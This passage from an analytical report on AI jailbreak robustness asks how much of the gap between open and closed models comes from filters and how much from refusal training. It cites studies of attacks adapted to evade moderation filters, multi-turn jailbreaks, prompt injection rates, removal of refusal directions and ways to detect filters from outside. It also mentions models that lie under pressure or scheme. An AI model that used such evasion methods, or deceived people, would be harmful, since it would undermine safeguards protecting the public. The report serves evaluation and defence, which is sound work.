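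The pass rates aren't attack success rates either, because an attack that passes the filter can still fail on the model. This hardly matters for Mistral, which TAP nearly always jailbroke. But on Llama 2 7B, TAP's attack success rate was 31% without a filter, while 39% of its attempts passed OpenAI's filter, so subtracting one from the other would wrongly suggest that the filter made the model less safe.

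The filters did much worse when the attacker took them into account. In a follow-up test, Xin and colleagues changed TAP so that it kept revising its prompt until the reply also passed OpenAI's moderation filter:

| TAP on Mistral 7B | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No filter | 97.6% |
| Filter, ordinary attack | 28.4% |
| Filter, attack adapted to it | 88.3% |

The filter cut the ordinary attack's success rate by 69 points but the adapted attack's by only nine. The adapted attack took only slightly more effort, averaging 3.4 rounds instead of 2.0. OpenAI's moderation API is a general-purpose filter, and Anthropic's specialised ones have held up much better against attackers who knew about them. But in a test that uses only static attacks, filters may appear to account for far more of the open-closed gap than they would against a persistent attacker.

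### Cheaper filters

Expensive filters are hard to run on every request, so cost affects which closed models have them. Cunningham and colleagues compared four generations of Anthropic's filters. People tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

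| Filter system | Computing cost, relative to the first | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The drop in the compute that filters add is the best-supported result. If the first system added about 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as the one Sharma and colleagues measured did, the newest would add less than 1%.

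The improvement in robustness is less certain. The newest system had the fewest vulnerabilities per attempt, but a system as weak as the first would have had about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The filters also protected different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that the filters mattered more than the models. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage system, but experts outside it found some for the version without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

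The paper also compares the newest system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, which suggests a more than sevenfold improvement. But in its own side-by-side results, the rate fell only from 0.073% to 0.050%, and both intermediate systems refused less.

The four systems did not include a model without filters, so the experiment shows how filters improved but can't be used to calculate by how many percentage points they lower the ASR.

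### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of vetted partners can use. Anthropic confirms in the system card that the two have the same weights, so comparing them looks like an ideal natural experiment.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 has additional classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, efforts to copy the model's abilities by training on its outputs, and work on building frontier AI models. At launch, the partners who used Mythos 5 to defend important software got it without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also announced a programme for selected biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. Anyone reporting a test of Mythos 5 therefore needs to specify which safeguards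 were off.

When Fable 5's new classifiers flag a request in Anthropic's apps, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The API blocks flagged requests by default, though developers can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer them. The same jailbreak on the same model can therefore produce a block in one test and an Opus 4.8 answer in another. In one set of tests, an AI investigator tried to get Fable 5 to cooperate with misuse, and more than half of the conversations fell back to Opus 4.8, so the resulting scores for Fable 5 partly reflect Opus 4.8's behavior.

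The system card has some results for both forms of the model, but not the most important pair:

| Test | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Fable 5, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests without a jailbreak, 16 policy areas | 97.09% harmless responses | 96.94% harmless responses |
| ExploitBench, building exploits for known flaws | Full code execution on more than half of 41 flaws | Safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs |
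| Malicious requests to a coding agent | 90.25% refused | Not reported |
| Automated jailbreaking on short cyber tasks | Not reported | 5% of tasks completed |

The nearly identical results in the first row don't show that the filters are useless, because the test included no jailbreaks and many of the 16 policy areas fall outside the new filters' subjects. Opus 4.8 was also about as likely as Fable 5 to respond harmlessly to requests that a filter sent to it. On Claude.ai, where Fable 5 also had a system prompt, its harmless response rate rose to 98.51%, which cut harmful responses by about half. In this test, Claude.ai's system prompt and settings probably reduced harmful responses more than the new filters did.

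ExploitBench shows a very large difference, but it measures how well the filters recognise exploit work when nobody is trying to evade the safeguards. The model worked for an average of 27 turns before the filters flagged it.

The automated jailbreaking test comes closest to measuring how much of the gap is due to filters. An attacking model had up to 400 turns to get each target to complete a task, and it could go back and try again after a block. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, both with their default cyber safeguards, but only 5% with Fable 5. A result for Mythos 5 would have separated the effect of the filters from that of the model, but Anthropic doesn't give one.

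Indirect evidence suggests that the filters made most of the difference. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 refused 90.25% of malicious requests to a coding agent, while Opus 4.8 refused 95.24%. If better refusal training had caused the fall from 57% to 5%, Mythos 5 should have refused more of these requests than Opus 4.8. The evidence is weak, because the coding requests had no jailbreaks and the tasks were different. Anthropic left Fable 5 out of the coding test because its filters would have hidden the model's own responses.

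Anthropic ran the same prompt injection attacks (hidden instructions) on Mythos 5 with and without safeguards. When the model was using a web browser, safeguards cut the success rate from 29.7% of attempts to 6.5%, and an updated set cut it to zero. In coding, where the model already resisted nearly every attack without safeguards, they cut the rate only from 0.45% to 0.41%. These results can't show how much safeguards lower jailbreak rates, because jailbreaks involve different attacks and safeguards.

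Fable 5's safeguards also changed soon after launch. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted access on June 12, reportedly after Amazon found a jailbreak that let the model search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone and brought it back on July 1 with a new system to detect and block jailbreak attempts. Results from early June and from July may therefore reflect different defences, even though the model name is the same.

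### Why filters cover biology better than most subjects

A filter only helps against harms that its developer has trained it to recognise. Anthropic's method starts with a written "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. Language models then generate training examples from the list. Each new subject needs its own list, more training data and more work to reduce false refusals.

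Developers have concentrated their filters on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because the potential harm is so large. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert trying to make such a weapon would need detailed and reliable answers at many steps. A filter that blocks most of those answers could be valuable even if it misses a few.

It's harder to decide what a filter should block in subjects where the same request often has both good and bad uses. A security engineer and a criminal may both ask how to exploit a software flaw. McKenzie and colleagues found that a persuasion-based attack worked better on a broad set of harmful requests than on unambiguous ones, and they suggest that it exploits requests with legitimate uses. A stricter filter would stop more of these attacks, but it would also block more requests from engineers.

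In FAR.AI's tests, all four services blocked most plain biology requests, but two blocked none about cyberattacks or explosives. The UK's AI Security Institute likewise needed far longer to jailbreak one closed model for biological misuse than for other harmful requests. If a tester compares the services FAR.AI tested with open-weight models run without filters, filters could create a wide gap in biology and almost none in explosives, and an average across subjects would hide that difference.

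Coverage also depends on how capable a developer thinks its models are. Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons, but with Fable 5 it began routing most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it did this because well-resourced attackers might use the model for dangerous research and because the model had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect a virus's outer shell. That ability is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

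### The cost to legitimate users

A filter can look robust simply by refusing legitimate requests. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes the range of biology questions that go to Opus 4.8 as "sometimes comically" broad. Xin and colleagues found that filters flagged harmless requests, such as one for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology, apparently because they contained sensitive words.

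An average refusal rate can hide how often a filter wrongly blocks particular users. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is about advanced chemistry, and all of a filter's mistakes fall on those conversations. If the filter wrongly refused 0.05% of all conversations, it would be blocking half of the chemistry ones. These numbers are invented, but the mistakes do seem to be concentrated. Sharma and colleagues report that false refusals rose more for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did.

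Anthropic accepts much of the criticism. It says it made Fable 5's safeguards deliberately cautious so it could release the model sooner, and that it plans to narrow them. It also points out that the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions and that an answer from Opus 4.8 is much better than a refusal. It offers researchers who need the stronger model versions with some safeguards removed, starting with a small number of organisations.

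These are reasonable answers for most users, who will rarely notice the filters. They help less if you're a biologist without special access, since most of your questions will go to the weaker model however legitimate they are. The usual measure of false refusals doesn't always reflect this problem. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless but sensitive requests in a test with routing switched on, but requests answered by Opus 4.8 presumably weren't counted as refusals.

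A system that sends nearly all biology questions elsewhere can have a very low ASR in biology without being good at telling dangerous questions from harmless ones. McKenzie and colleagues set all the filters they compared to refuse the same share of harmless queries, so none could gain an advantage just by refusing more. A comparison of open and closed models would need a similar adjustment to show which models' safeguards are better at recognising harm.

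## How much of the gap is the model's own training?

When a service's filters are off, any remaining resistance comes from the model's training, sometimes helped by a system prompt. Anthropic's filter experiments don't give a single figure for this resistance because the result depended so heavily on the attacks. Comparing a developer's open-weight and closed models is more informative. If companies trained their closed models to resist jailbreaks better, their open models should do worse against the same attacks. OpenAI's results show no such difference, and Google's show a difference of eight or nine points. Differences between developers are much larger.

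### How refusal training works

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, which teaches it little about refusing. Developers can leave out dangerous material at this stage, as OpenAI did with some data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it trained gpt-oss. Refusals come mainly from later training, for which developers have several methods:

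- In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects harmful requests with suitable refusals and trains the model to reproduce the refusals.
- In preference training, each request comes with two replies, such as a refusal and a harmful answer, and training makes the refusal more likely relative to the answer.
- In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a person or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.
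- In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for gpt-oss, the model learns to reason about a written safety policy before it answers.

Developers usually combine these. According to the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI first fine-tuned the model on examples of reasoning about its refusal policy, then used reinforcement learning on harmful and harmless requests so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything. xAI also had the model itself apply attacks during training.

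Reasoning seems to help a model use what it has learned. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that warning the model about jailbreaks greatly reduced the attack success rate, which the company attributes to the model's ability to reason through the policy. So even with all filters off, a tester who includes such a warning may get a much lower rate than one who doesn't.

### OpenAI's open and hosted models

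OpenAI compared its two gpt-oss models with o4-mini, a closed reasoning model that was part of ChatGPT at the time. It inserted known jailbreaks into requests that break its policies, using a method based on StrongREJECT, and had a grading model check the replies. These are the shares of unsafe replies:

| Type of request | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini (hosted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 2.1% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
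| Violence | 1.7% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Sexual content | 1.1% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Average | 1.4% | 2.7% | 1.8% |

The larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, did slightly better on average than the closed model, o4-mini, and the smaller open model did slightly worse. OpenAI doesn't say whether o4-mini's filters were on. If they were, gpt-oss-120b matched a filtered service through training alone. If they were off, the two models' training was about equally effective. On a harder test without jailbreaks and with more realistic conversations, gpt-oss-120b beat o4-mini in nine of eleven categories.

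The jailbreak test was easy for all three models, though, so it could have missed a difference that newer attacks would reveal. OpenAI also found that the open models were more likely than o4-mini to obey the user when a user's message conflicted with the system prompt. o4-mini resisted 99.3% of attempts to extract the system prompt, while gpt-oss-120b resisted 83.2%. OpenAI warns that developers may therefore be less able to prevent jailbreaks of gpt-oss by adding instructions to the system prompt. A product built on o4-mini could be harder to jailbreak than one built on gpt-oss even if the models on their own are equally robust.

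### Google's Gemma and Gemini

The nearest equivalent for Google comes from a study of a training method. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, ran the same jailbreaks on several open-weight Gemma models and the closed Gemini 2.5 Flash, before and after extra training. The method uses the model's own refusals:

1. Find harmful requests that the model refuses when asked plainly but answers when someone wraps them in a jailbreak.
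2. Record the model's refusal of the plain request.
3. Train the model to give the same refusal to the wrapped request.

This took between 830 and 1,330 examples per model and one pass through the data. The team then tested the models on two sets of jailbroken requests, ClearHarm and WildguardTest, with these ASRs:

| Model | ClearHarm, before | ClearHarm, after | WildguardTest, before | WildguardTest, after |
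|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 3.5% | 44.4% | 17.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 33.7% | 51.4% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 11.0% | 55.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (closed) | 67.8% | 2.9% | 47.2% | 8.4% |

Before the extra training, Gemini's ASR was 8.6 points lower than Gemma 3 27B's on ClearHarm and 8.3 points lower on WildguardTest. Both differences are too large to be due to chance. But the older Gemma 2 27B did about as well as Gemini, slightly worse on one test and slightly better on the other. These results are probably for the model without filters, because Irpan and colleagues don't mention any, they were retraining Gemini themselves, and an effective filter would be unlikely to allow an ASR of 68%.

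Brief training cut Gemini's attack success rate on ClearHarm by 65 points, more than seven times its original advantage over Gemma 3 27B. A difference of eight or nine points could easily come from how much of this kind of training each model got.

The extra training also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests. On one set of harmless requests that look harmful, the share it answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9%, and on another from 98.1% to 73.1%. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training would fix this, but they didn't try it. They also measured only whether the model refused, not how useful its harmful answers were. A developer can apparently get a much lower ASR by accepting more false refusals, so two models' rates may differ because their developers made different product choices, even if their methods are equally good.

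### Eight open-weight models compared

Open-weight models differ widely from one another, as we would expect if training matters this much. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight of them for Cisco in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts. In a separate test, an attacking model held conversations of about five to ten turns with each one, adapting to its replies. These attacks covered 96 malicious aims and used five strategies, such as starting with innocent questions and escalating gradually.

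| Model | Developer | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 22% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 17% | 87% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 13% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | 18% | 80% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 6% | 54% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu AI | 7% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 6% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Google | 15% | 26% |

The multi-turn jailbreak rates span 67 percentage points, a range about as wide as many published gaps between open and closed models. Chang and colleagues ran the models locally or through APIs and don't mention any filters, so filters are unlikely to explain most of the spread.

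The single-turn ASR for gpt-oss-20b was 6% here, close to the 2 to 4% that OpenAI measured, but its multi-turn ASR was 40%. A model can therefore resist nearly all known single-prompt jailbreaks and still be vulnerable to multi-turn ones. OpenAI's comparison with o4-mini included no multi-turn jailbreaks, so o4-mini might have done better on them or just as badly.

Chang and colleagues attribute the spread to developers' priorities. In their view, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba concentrated on capability and left safety to whoever deploys the model, while Google and OpenAI put more work into safety training. They base this on the companies' own documents. Meta tells developers that they are "in the driver seat" on safety, and Mistral acknowledges that its model has no moderation mechanisms. Chang and colleagues found no discussion of safety in the technical reports of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral.

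This account is plausible, and other evidence supports it. Irpan and colleagues showed that training can change a model's ASR by tens of points. Meta's Llama 2 was unusually hard to jailbreak in several earlier tests, but its Llama 3.3 was among the weakest here. Still, reading a company's documents after seeing its results provides only weak evidence of a cause, especially with only eight models.

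The account fits Google worst. Gemma's ASR rose only slightly between the two tests, which Chang and colleagues treat as a sign of careful alignment, but the increase was small partly because its single-turn ASR was already the fourth highest of the eight. The model they tested has only one billion parameters, far fewer than the others, and may have been too weak to follow a long, indirect conversation to its harmful end. The same problem may have affected some results in the MLCommons benchmark. The larger Gemma 3 models that Irpan and colleagues tested weren't especially robust.

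GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old model, both carried out the multi-turn attacks and judged whether they succeeded. A stronger attacker might have raised the lowest rates, and a better judge could have raised or lowered any of them. Chang and colleagues describe multi-turn attacks as two to ten times as successful as single prompts, but the ratio in their results ranges from 1.7 to 8.5, and the single-prompt and multi-turn tests used different requests.

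Chang heads AI threat research at Cisco, and Conley works on its security product, AI Defense, according to Cisco's summary of the study. The team ran the tests with part of AI Defense, and the paper recommends that companies put guardrails, a kind of product Cisco sells, around open-weight models. This commercial interest is a reason to be wary of the paper's more alarming language and its advice to buy protection. It's less of a reason to doubt the ranking, since Cisco has no obvious interest in making Mistral look worse than OpenAI.

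### Closed models with their filters off

Few system cards give a jailbreak rate for a closed model without its filters. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic published the most relevant jailbreak result only with Fable 5's filters on. The clearest exceptions are xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and its card for Grok 4.20, which both report jailbreak tests on the "underlying model" and describe the input filters separately.

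xAI tested Grok 4.20 on several thousand harmful single-message requests in six languages, with and without jailbreak templates. Without a jailbreak, the model answered almost none. With a jailbreak in the user's message, it answered 1%, or 2% when several copies of the model worked together. With a jailbreak in the system prompt, it answered 0%. If these results held for all attacks, Grok 4.20 would hardly need a filter.

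Other results in the same card are much worse. Without any jailbreak, Grok 4.20 carried out 30% of explicitly malicious tasks when it acted as an agent (a model that takes actions with tools). In an automated audit, where another model built detailed scenarios, Grok 4.20 went along with misuse 14% of the time in chat. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, the rate was 32%, twice that of the older Grok 4. xAI attributes the increase to better instruction following. Ordinary instructions in the system prompt therefore worked about a third of the time, even though jailbreak templates placed there had no effect.

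xAI later stopped separating the model from its filters in this way. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives jailbreak rates only with production safeguards on: 0.04% for the company's standard set, 3.9% for StrongREJECT and 1.0% for long conversations. The card covers training, system prompts and filters as layers of one defence, so nobody outside the company can tell which layer stopped an attack.

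These in-house tests can greatly underestimate a model's vulnerability. The same card gives Grok 4.5's rates as 0.73% on the standard set and 1.5% on StrongREJECT. But when FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 through xAI's API, most of the expert-built attacks were universal jailbreaks. The goals and attacks were different, and the API may have had fewer filters than xAI's test set-up, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole discrepancy. A company's standard set consists largely of attacks it already knows about and can train against.

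The best evidence covering more than one company comes from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models for the tests. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models, using 60 forbidden questions with about 20 jailbreak variations each. It scored each model on the worst tenth of its replies, which is stricter than averaging over all of them.

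The reasoning models, o3, o4-mini and the two Claude models, were all robust, with scattered failures. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't reason before answering, did clearly worse. OpenAI's models scored a little higher than Anthropic's, but OpenAI's staff read the replies and concluded that most of this difference came from grading errors. The automatic grader often marked tactful redirections as failures, and Claude gave more of them than the other models.

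GPT-4o, a closed model still in wide use at the time, was easier to jailbreak than o4-mini in this test. In OpenAI's other test, o4-mini was about level with the open-weight gpt-oss models. The two tests used different questions, but together they suggest that the gpt-oss models were better trained to resist jailbreaks than GPT-4o was.

Newer training doesn't always produce better refusals either. Anthropic ran its standard harmful-request tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, the less guarded version of its September 2026 model. The model gave undesirable answers to single requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, although it was more capable than its predecessor. Safety instructions in the system prompt on Claude.ai improved its behaviour. The tests used no jailbreaks, but the result shows that a closed model's trained refusals can weaken from one release to the next. Filters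 would hide some of that decline from anyone who tested only the public version.

### Refusal and alignment

People often treat a low ASR as a sign that a model is better aligned. Microsoft makes a similar connection in its model catalogue, where it describes Grok 4 as "less aligned" than other models it had evaluated and presents the model's lower scores on jailbreak benchmarks as a result. Someone might likewise conclude that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is more aligned because it refused openly malicious cyber requests without a filter.

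A model is aligned, in the usual sense, if its aims are what its developers and users would want them to be. An ASR measures how reliably the model refuses jailbreak attempts. A model with bad aims could refuse every attempt, because training rewards refusing and giving a stranger a harmful answer may not further those aims. A jailbreak could also succeed against a model with good aims if the user deceived it about why they were asking.

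A model can also fail a jailbreak test with a fairly reasonable answer. In OpenAI's tests, both Claude models were most vulnerable to requests in the past tense. When asked which tactics had been most effective for promoting racism in the past, they listed examples such as segregation laws and propaganda, and noted why the history matters. OpenAI counted this as a failure, though a history teacher might have given much the same answer.

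Models that score well on one of the two properties don't always score well on the other. In the same exchange, o4-mini resisted jailbreaks well but did poorly on tests of scheming, which can include deceiving people to achieve a goal. Grok 4.20 had jailbreak rates of 0 to 2% but lied in 27% of cases on a version of MASK, a test that pressures a model to contradict what it believes.

#### The case for well-generalised values

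Robust refusal could still be evidence of good values. Nobody can train a model on every possible jailbreak, so a model that resists attacks unlike any in its training has presumably learned something more general than a list of tricks, plausibly a disposition to avoid causing harm. OpenAI also found that its reasoning models tended to do best across very different tests, with o3 among the best on both jailbreaks and scheming. One would expect this if the models understood the policy and didn't just recognise forbidden phrases.

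Training can also reduce harmful behaviour without relying on the usual refusal mechanism. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used detectors of harmfulness in a model's internal activity to guide its training. In one experiment, a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals had already been removed was trained with the best detector. It then resisted two attacks better than the original Llama 3 8B, including one that supplies the first words of a compliant answer for the model to continue. Removing the refusal direction, the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing, had little effect on the trained models. The researchers caution that neither attack was designed to defeat their method, and that earlier defences of this kind have failed against attacks designed to defeat them.

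#### The case for narrow training

Refusal in ordinary models often seems to be a small addition that someone can remove without changing much else. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) finds one internal direction whose removal disables refusal, trains the model to refuse without it, then finds the new direction the model now depends on and repeats the process. The need for several rounds suggests that standard training leaves refusal dependent on very little. Irpan and colleagues cite a related hypothesis that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, so an attacker who gets past those has a much easier time.

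*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) removed the refusal direction from a range of models and counted how many harmful requests they still refused. GLM-4 and Llama 3.3 both lost refusals, with Llama 3.3 losing the most. A small model whose developers had rewritten its original training text and added safety labels lost far fewer. So refusal can be easier or harder to remove, depending on how early and how broadly the developer trains for it, and an ordinary attack success rate wouldn't show the difference.

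These experiments don't prove that refusal is superficial, because someone with the weights can alter almost any trait, including a deep one. How easily a trait can be removed doesn't measure how sincerely a model holds it, if a model can hold a trait sincerely at all. The pattern of failures is better evidence that refusal is superficial. The Claude models resisted elaborate old jailbreaks but sometimes complied when the tense of a request was changed. Grok 4.20 ignored jailbreak templates but followed plainly worded bad instructions, and Grok 4.5 did very well on xAI's attacks and very badly on FAR.AI's. If these models had learned to avoid harm in general, their refusals should not depend so much on whether an attack is familiar.

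At present, a low ASR on published jailbreaks is mostly evidence that the developer has trained against them. A low ASR on attacks the developer has never seen, with filters off and over long conversations, would be better evidence that the model resists jailbreaks in general. It still wouldn't show how the model behaves when nobody is asking for anything harmful. Tests of honesty or scheming can find problems there that jailbreak tests can't.

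## How can robustness be attributed to the model or to the system around it?

Most tests of a closed model produce a single attack success rate (ASR), for the version the public gets. To find out how much of its resistance comes from training and how much from filters, a tester has to run the same attacks on four versions of the system: one with no safeguards, one with refusal training only, one with filters only, and one with both.

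### The four-cell test

Suppose the four versions have these ASRs (the numbers are invented):

| | Filters off | Filters on |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal training | 100% | 10% |
| Refusal training | 40% | 8% |

Training alone stops 60% of the attacks, and filters alone stop 90%. If the two worked independently, the filters would also stop 90% of the attacks that get past the training, so 10% of 40%, or 4%, would succeed. With both in place, 8% succeed, so training and filters tend to fail on some of the same attacks. That could easily happen, since a good disguise may hide the purpose of a request from both the model and the filter.

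Because of this overlap, how much the filters contribute depends on whether the model already has refusal training. Adding them to the untrained model removes 90 points, but adding them to the trained model removes only 32. Training removes 60 points if it comes first and two if it comes second. A company deciding whether its filters are worth their cost needs the 32-point figure, because its model already has refusal training. The 90-point figure is the relevant one for someone who wants to put filters around an open model that no longer refuses anything.

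The Shapley average, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, gives each safeguard a single number by averaging its contribution over every possible order:

- Filters: (90 + 32) / 2 = 61 points
- Training: (60 + 2) / 2 = 31 points

The two shares add up to 92 points, the full drop from 100% to 8%. But the average is only a convention. It gives equal weight to both orders, although hardly any company puts filters around an untrained model. The split also depends on the scale. The filters get 66% of the credit if we measure the drop in percentage points, but 77% if we average the logarithms of the ratios by which each safeguard reduces the ASR. If testers publish all four ASRs, readers can do whichever calculation suits their question.

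For a closed model, only the developer can supply the versions with safeguards missing. The version without refusal training is usually a "helpful-only" model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI has given outside testers access with normal filters, access with filters disabled, and helpful-only models. Those are close to the versions the test requires.

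Sometimes three of the four combinations of training and filters are nearly enough to divide the credit between them. In Anthropic's test of its filters, the ASR was 16% with no safeguards, 14% with training only and 0.5% with both, but filters were not tested alone. Since training stopped only two points of attacks, filters alone would have let through at most 2.5%, which is the 0.5% that beat both safeguards plus those two points. The filters' Shapley share must therefore be between 13.5 and 14.5 of the 15.5-point total reduction.

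With static attacks, a developer can fill all four cells from two runs, one with the trained model and one with the helpful-only model, by letting the filters score every exchange without blocking any. Each run records the model's replies and which exchanges the filters would have blocked, which gives that model's ASR with and without filters. Adaptive attacks need a separate run for each cell, because an attacker who gets a block message will probably try something different from one who gets a refusal.

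### Splitting a gap in steps

A tester can divide a gap between an open and a closed model in a similar way, by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a tester gets these results, which are also invented:

1. Direct attacks on the open model, without filters, have an ASR of 60%.
2. Direct attacks on the closed model, with its filters off, have an ASR of 45%.
3. Direct attacks on the closed model, with its filters on, have an ASR of 12%.
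4. Transfer attacks on the closed model, with its filters on, have an ASR of 3%.

A paper that gave only the first and last results would report a gap of 57 points. The steps divide the gap into 15 points for training, 33 for filters and 9 for failed transfer. The 15 points for training also include every other difference between the two bare models, such as size and capability.

Taking the steps in another order can change the shares. Suppose transfer attacks on the closed model have an ASR of 20% with its filters off, and direct attacks on the open model have an ASR of 18% when the tester puts the same filters around it. The 57 points can then divide in at least three ways:

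| Order of changes | Training | Filters | Failed transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, filters, attacks | 15 | 33 | 9 |
| Model, attacks, filters | 15 | 17 | 25 |
| Filters, model, attacks | 6 | 42 | 9 |

The filters' share ranges from 17 to 42 points, even though the systems and attacks are the same. A full Shapley average for three changes would require eight ASRs, one for each combination, and would average over the six possible orders of the changes.

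It's usually better to leave failed transfer out, because it isn't a safeguard and it disappears once somebody attacks the closed model directly. The gap to explain is then 48 points. Training accounts for 15 of them and filters for 33, or 6 and 42 if the two are considered in the opposite order, so the order matters much less than it does with failed transfer included.

An outsider can measure three of the four steps without the developer's cooperation. The exception is the second, the closed model with its filters off. Without that measurement, an outsider can still separate the 9 points for failed transfer, but can't tell how much of the other 48 comes from training and how much from filters. CAISI had versions of two closed models with the filters off.

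The estimate for each step also has a margin of error. If the tester uses 100 goals per step and treats the results as independent, the estimate for training is 15 points, plus or minus 14. With 1,000 goals, the margin falls to about 4 points. Using the same goals at every step usually narrows it further.

### Signs of a filter from outside

Without the developer's help, a tester can look for traces that a filter leaves in the service's responses.

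| Sign | Likely cause | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| An error code or filter notice instead of a reply | A filter blocked the request or the reply | The filter may belong to a hosting company and not to the developer |
| A reply that breaks off, with a code giving a safety reason for stopping | An output filter cut it off | Some services may use the same code when the model itself refuses |
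| The same refusal, word for word, for very different requests | The service sent a standard message | Training can teach a model a stock phrase |
| A refusal that arrives sooner than the model normally starts writing | An input filter blocked the request | Server load varies, and short refusals are quick to write |

An explicit code is the best of these signs, and timing is probably the weakest. A tester who relies on timing should at least compare how long refusals take with how long replies take to harmless prompts of the same length, sent at about the same time. Timing is more informative with a reasoning model, which may reason for several seconds before it refuses.

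A filter may have been present even if none of these signs appear. A service can route a flagged request to another model, which then writes an ordinary refusal in its own words. It can also add a safety instruction to the prompt and leave the main model to refuse.

Some testers, including Timm and colleagues and Artificial Analysis, now count blocks and refusals separately. These counts show which safeguard acted first, not how much each one contributes. In the invented four-cell example, an input filter would stop 90 of 100 attacks before they reached the model, and the model's training would lead it to refuse two more. If the same filter screened replies instead, the model would refuse 60 attacks first and the filter would stop 32. The ASR is 8% either way, but judging by the counts, the filter would seem nearly three times as important in the first case.

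### RefusalBench

The most detailed attempt to interpret such signs comes from a study of refusals, not jailbreaks. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, sent protein-design requests to 19 models through public APIs in May 2026. Their 141 prompts form 47 sets of three. Each set asks for the same kind of work on three different targets:

- a benign target, which is an ordinary human protein
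- a borderline target from an organism that needs a high-security laboratory or is on the World Health Organization's list of priority pathogens
- a dual-use target, such as a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens

The task stays the same within a set, so a difference in refusals should come from the target. Every model got the same short system prompt and five tries at each request, and three language models from companies outside the test judged the replies.

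Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, so the widest difference in the study was between two open-weight models. The four Claude models refused between 75% and 91% of requests.

#### An odds ratio of 21

After adjusting for task type and target risk, Weidener and colleagues found that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The odds are the chance of a refusal divided by the chance of no refusal, so this doesn't mean that Anthropic's models refused 21 times as often. The figure also combines targets on which the gap differed widely. On benign targets, Anthropic's models refused 43.8% of the time and the others 12.9%, a ratio of 3.4 in the rates and 5.3 in the odds. On borderline targets, the rates were 93.1% and 16.5%, and the odds ratio was about 68.

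The estimate is also much less precise than it first appears. When Weidener and colleagues analyzed 12,684 responses and allowed for similarities between responses to the same prompt, the 95% interval ran from 14.6 to 30.3. But the comparison is between developers, and the responses came from only 18 models, four of them Anthropic's. We would learn little about how another Anthropic model would behave from thousands more responses from the same 18 models. Allowing for similarities between responses from the same model widened the interval to between 5.7 and 77.6. Weidener and colleagues call this wider interval the honest one, and even its lower end is a large effect.

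#### Model or access path?

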